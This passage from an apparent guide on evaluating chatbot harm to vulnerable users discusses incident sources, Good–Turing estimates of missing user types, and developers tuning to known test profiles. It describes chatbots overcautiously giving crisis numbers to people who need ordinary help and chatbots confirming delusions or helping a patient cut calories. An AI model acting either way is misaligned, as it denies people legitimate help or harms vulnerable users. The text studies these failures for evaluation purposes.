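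Different sources also draw attention to different people. Researchers writing for Stuff (2026) analysed news articles about chatbots and mental health, and found that suicide was the outcome in more than half of the cases whose severity was clearly described. Four of the 185 reports described a death by suicide, while 57% mentioned social isolation. An evaluator who read only the news would have little reason to list isolated people.

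### Starting from the failure

Another approach is to collect failures first and then ask who the users were. Bergson and colleagues searched medical notes for mentions of AI, identified the patients harmed by chatbot use, and then compared their ages and histories. But they had limited the search to people with a psychotic disorder, so it could not find anyone harmed in another way. Abesadze and colleagues summarised a similar review of notes in a large psychiatric service. Its 38 patients included people with eating disorders, obsessive-compulsive symptoms and suicidal thoughts as well as delusions. In some cases the chatbot had helped a patient cut calories, which a search for psychosis would have missed.

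Chat logs show exactly what the chatbot wrote, but often little about the user. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the logs of 19 people who had suffered harm. Abesadze and colleagues report that these logs contain 391,562 messages, but give the age and sex of only four participants. With so little background, evaluators may learn how the chatbots failed but not which groups to add.

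Interviews can supply background that chat transcripts may lack. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with people who said they had lost touch with reality after using general-purpose chatbots. An interviewer can ask when the person stopped sleeping, who noticed, and what they had given up for the chatbot. Such interviews reach only people who have recovered enough to talk about what happened, but families can speak for the others. The Wongbandue transcript contains garbled messages and a mention of a stroke, while his family told Reuters about the dementia appointment and the day he got lost.

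An evaluator can turn any of these cases into test users. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) modelled its simulated users on reported cases of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. For a newly found group, the evaluator should change identifying details but keep whatever made the replies dangerous. In the Wongbandue case, that means keeping the confusion and the repeated question about whether the woman was real.

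### Estimating how much is still missing

An evaluator who has sorted many incidents by type of user can estimate the chance that the next one will involve a new type. The Good–Turing estimate, developed by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good, divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If nine types occur only once among 60 incidents, the chance that the next incident involves a new type is about 9 ÷ 60, or 15%.

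This works because one of the 60 incidents, picked at random, can be treated as the next one to arrive. Its type would be new only if none of the other 59 incidents shared it. That is true of nine incidents, so the chance of a new type is 9 in 60.

The 15% is an estimate of the share of future incidents that will involve types not yet seen. It doesn't measure how many types are missing or how serious they are. It is also imprecise because there are so few incidents. If five other types occurred exactly twice, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 29%.

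The result depends on how finely the evaluator sorts cases into types. If "man over 70 after a stroke" and "woman over 70 with early dementia" are separate types, each might occur once. Combining them into "older people with cognitive impairment" would remove two single cases and lower the estimate to 7 ÷ 60, or 12%. The evaluator should set the sorting rules first and have a second person apply them.

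The calculation wrongly assumes that incidents are independent random draws from the same population. A news story about one death may prompt other families to report similar ones. If 20 more reports of an already known type arrive this way, the estimate falls from 15% to 11% (9 ÷ 80), although the evaluator has learned nothing about the other groups. Chatbots also change, so incidents from 2025 may not predict the types that a newer model will produce. A group whose members have nobody to report for them may never appear in the reports.

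So the estimate describes only the source of the reports. An evaluator can still use it to decide when to stop reading that source. If the estimate for news stories has fallen to 3% while the one for user complaints is 20%, the evaluator should spend the next hours reading complaints. The estimate is more trustworthy for failures from the exploration reserve, because the evaluator draws those profiles at random, but it still covers only the kinds of people that the random process can create.

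### When developers tune to the list

Once developers know which profiles a test contains, they can improve the chatbot's score without making it much safer for other people. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that fixed test questions can lead to this, whether or not anyone intends it. They suggest that chatbots may behave differently with different user profiles partly because developers gave some profiles more attention than others in safety training. Their own profiles and data are public, so other researchers can check the work, but developers can also train on them.

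An evaluator can find the difference by writing new profiles of test users who fit the same groups but whom the developer has never seen, then running both sets on the old and new versions of the chatbot. The following figures are invented to illustrate what to look for.

| Failure rate | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Known profiles from listed groups | 10% | 2% |
| Fresh profiles from listed groups | 10% | 6% |
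| Fresh profiles from unlisted groups | 12% | 12% |

The known profiles suggest a fall of eight percentage points, but the fall was only half as large for new people in the same groups, and the unlisted groups did not improve. Testing the old version on the fresh profiles matters because those profiles might be harder. Each figure comes from 300 different conversations, so the gap between 2% and 6% is unlikely to be chance.

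A profile stops being a fresh test once the developer has read its conversations. The evaluator can keep some profiles secret, report only their failure rates, and replace them after each round with profiles based on new incidents. Developers need examples to fix problems, so it makes sense to share the old set's conversations once the new set is ready.

Tuning a chatbot to fix a failure with one group of users can also create a failure with another. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that making a chatbot more empathetic, to stop it enabling harm, could make users more dependent on it. A developer that did this to improve its results with suicidal users might make the chatbot worse for lonely ones. An evaluator who had stopped testing the chatbot with lonely users because they seemed low-risk would not notice the change.

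### People who merely resemble a listed group

A chatbot that has learned to be careful with suicidal users may give a crisis number to a novelist writing about suicide. One trained on manic users may question the judgment of a tired new parent with a sound business plan. These replies can insult or discourage people who need ordinary help, and may lead them to hide facts about themselves or switch to a less careful chatbot.

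Such people can easily outnumber the people in danger. If a chatbot treated everyone flagged by the invented classifier for psychosis and mania described earlier as ill, six in ten of its cautious replies would go to people who are not ill. ChatGPT may have made this kind of mistake when it offered crisis resources to teenagers asking about ADHD.

Tests that count only dangerous replies reward excessive caution. A chatbot that answered everything with a hotline number would never encourage a suicide plan or confirm a delusion. Control users can reveal this overcaution if the judge also checks whether they got the help they asked for. Many tests use healthy adults as controls, but they are too easy for a cautious chatbot because they give it no reason to suspect anything. Better controls share the surface features of a listed group without its danger. If the group is represented by a manic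 user who sleeps three hours a night and wants to put her savings into a business, a good control is a new parent who sleeps just as little, has already arranged a loan, and wants help with a budget.

Suppose an update cuts dangerous replies to manic users from 10% to 4%, but raises needless warnings to users who resemble them but are not manic from 3% to 15%. If manic users are 0.07% of all users and the lookalikes are 2%, the update prevents 42 dangerous replies per million users and adds 2,400 needless warnings, or about 57 for each dangerous reply prevented. The update is worthwhile if one dangerous reply is more than about 57 times as bad as a needless warning. Many people would accept that trade when savings or lives are at stake, but an evaluator who tested only manic users would not know about the added warnings.
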